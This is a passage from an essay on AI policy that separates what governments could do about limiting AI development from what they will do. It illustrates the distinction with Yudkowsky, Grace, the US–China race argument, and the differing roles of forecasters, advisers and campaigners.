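Both sides in this debate can confuse what governments will do with what they can do. It is a mistake to conclude that governments cannot do something because they will not, or that something is a serious prospect because they could do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to the first mistake in a 2022 essay that Grace quotes. He wrote that "we can't just 'decide not to build AGI'" because GPUs are everywhere and people keep publishing better algorithms, which are reasons about ability. But he also argued that if the leading developers held back, others would be able to build dangerous AI within about two years, and that people who disdained safety ran some of the large AI organizations. That argument is partly a prediction about what people would choose. Other developers' choices do limit what one careful company can achieve, but governments could forbid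 those developers to proceed. Yudkowsky allowed for an exception if hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide, and in 2025 he co-wrote a book urging governments to stop AI development. His "can't" was therefore too strong if "we" included governments.

Grace replies to the version of this argument that involves China. Suppose the United States would limit AI but feels unable to because China would race ahead. Then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could choose to remove that obstacle by proposing that both slow down, and the United States would agree.

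A milder form of the second mistake appears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop work on superintelligence. The paper offers evidence about will as well as ability. A section titled "The Increasing Likelihood of a Stable Moratorium" cites the 2023 open letter, polls, a declaration of concern signed by 28 countries and the creation of government AI safety institutes, and concludes that the issue has become a mainstream priority. But none of these committed a country to limit training, and the American and British institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Even if a moratorium has become ten times as likely, it could still be very unlikely.

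### Who is asking?

An adviser, a campaigner and a forecaster can give different answers about the same policy without contradicting one another. Suppose a US–Chinese limit on training compute has a 5 percent chance of adoption in the next two years.

The forecaster should say 5 percent, counting unwillingness like any other obstacle. Publishing that number may discourage people, as the newspaper column did in the example of the ten legislators, but if the forecaster raised it to encourage them, the forecasts would soon be useless to everyone. The forecaster should instead add conditional forecasts, such as a 25 percent chance if the president endorses the limit. These are just as honest and show campaigners where to apply pressure.

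An adviser to the president should treat the president's willingness as undecided, and the views of the Chinese government and the Senate as obstacles. The adviser might say that the president could offer China a limit tomorrow, that China would probably refuse at first, and that inspectors would need a year of training. An adviser who leaves the option out because the president won't like it has made the president's decision for him. But an adviser who has only ten minutes with the president might reasonably spend them on a bill that could pass this year.

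Campaigners are trying to change the government's unwillingness, so a low chance of success doesn't settle whether they should try. That depends on how much the campaign could raise the chance and what else the same people could do with their time. A skeptic of an AI treaty pointed out that Congress and the states could abolish the Electoral College by amending the Constitution, but that this isn't really feasible for one citizen who wants it. A campaigner can accept that and still truthfully tell the public that governments could and should limit AI, but telling donors that victory is near would be dishonest.

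Many people do more than one of these jobs, and they can avoid confusion by saying which question they are answering. Amodei, for example, doubted that China would join a pause but said it was worth trying. The first remark was a forecast and the second was advice, and a person can consistently believe both.
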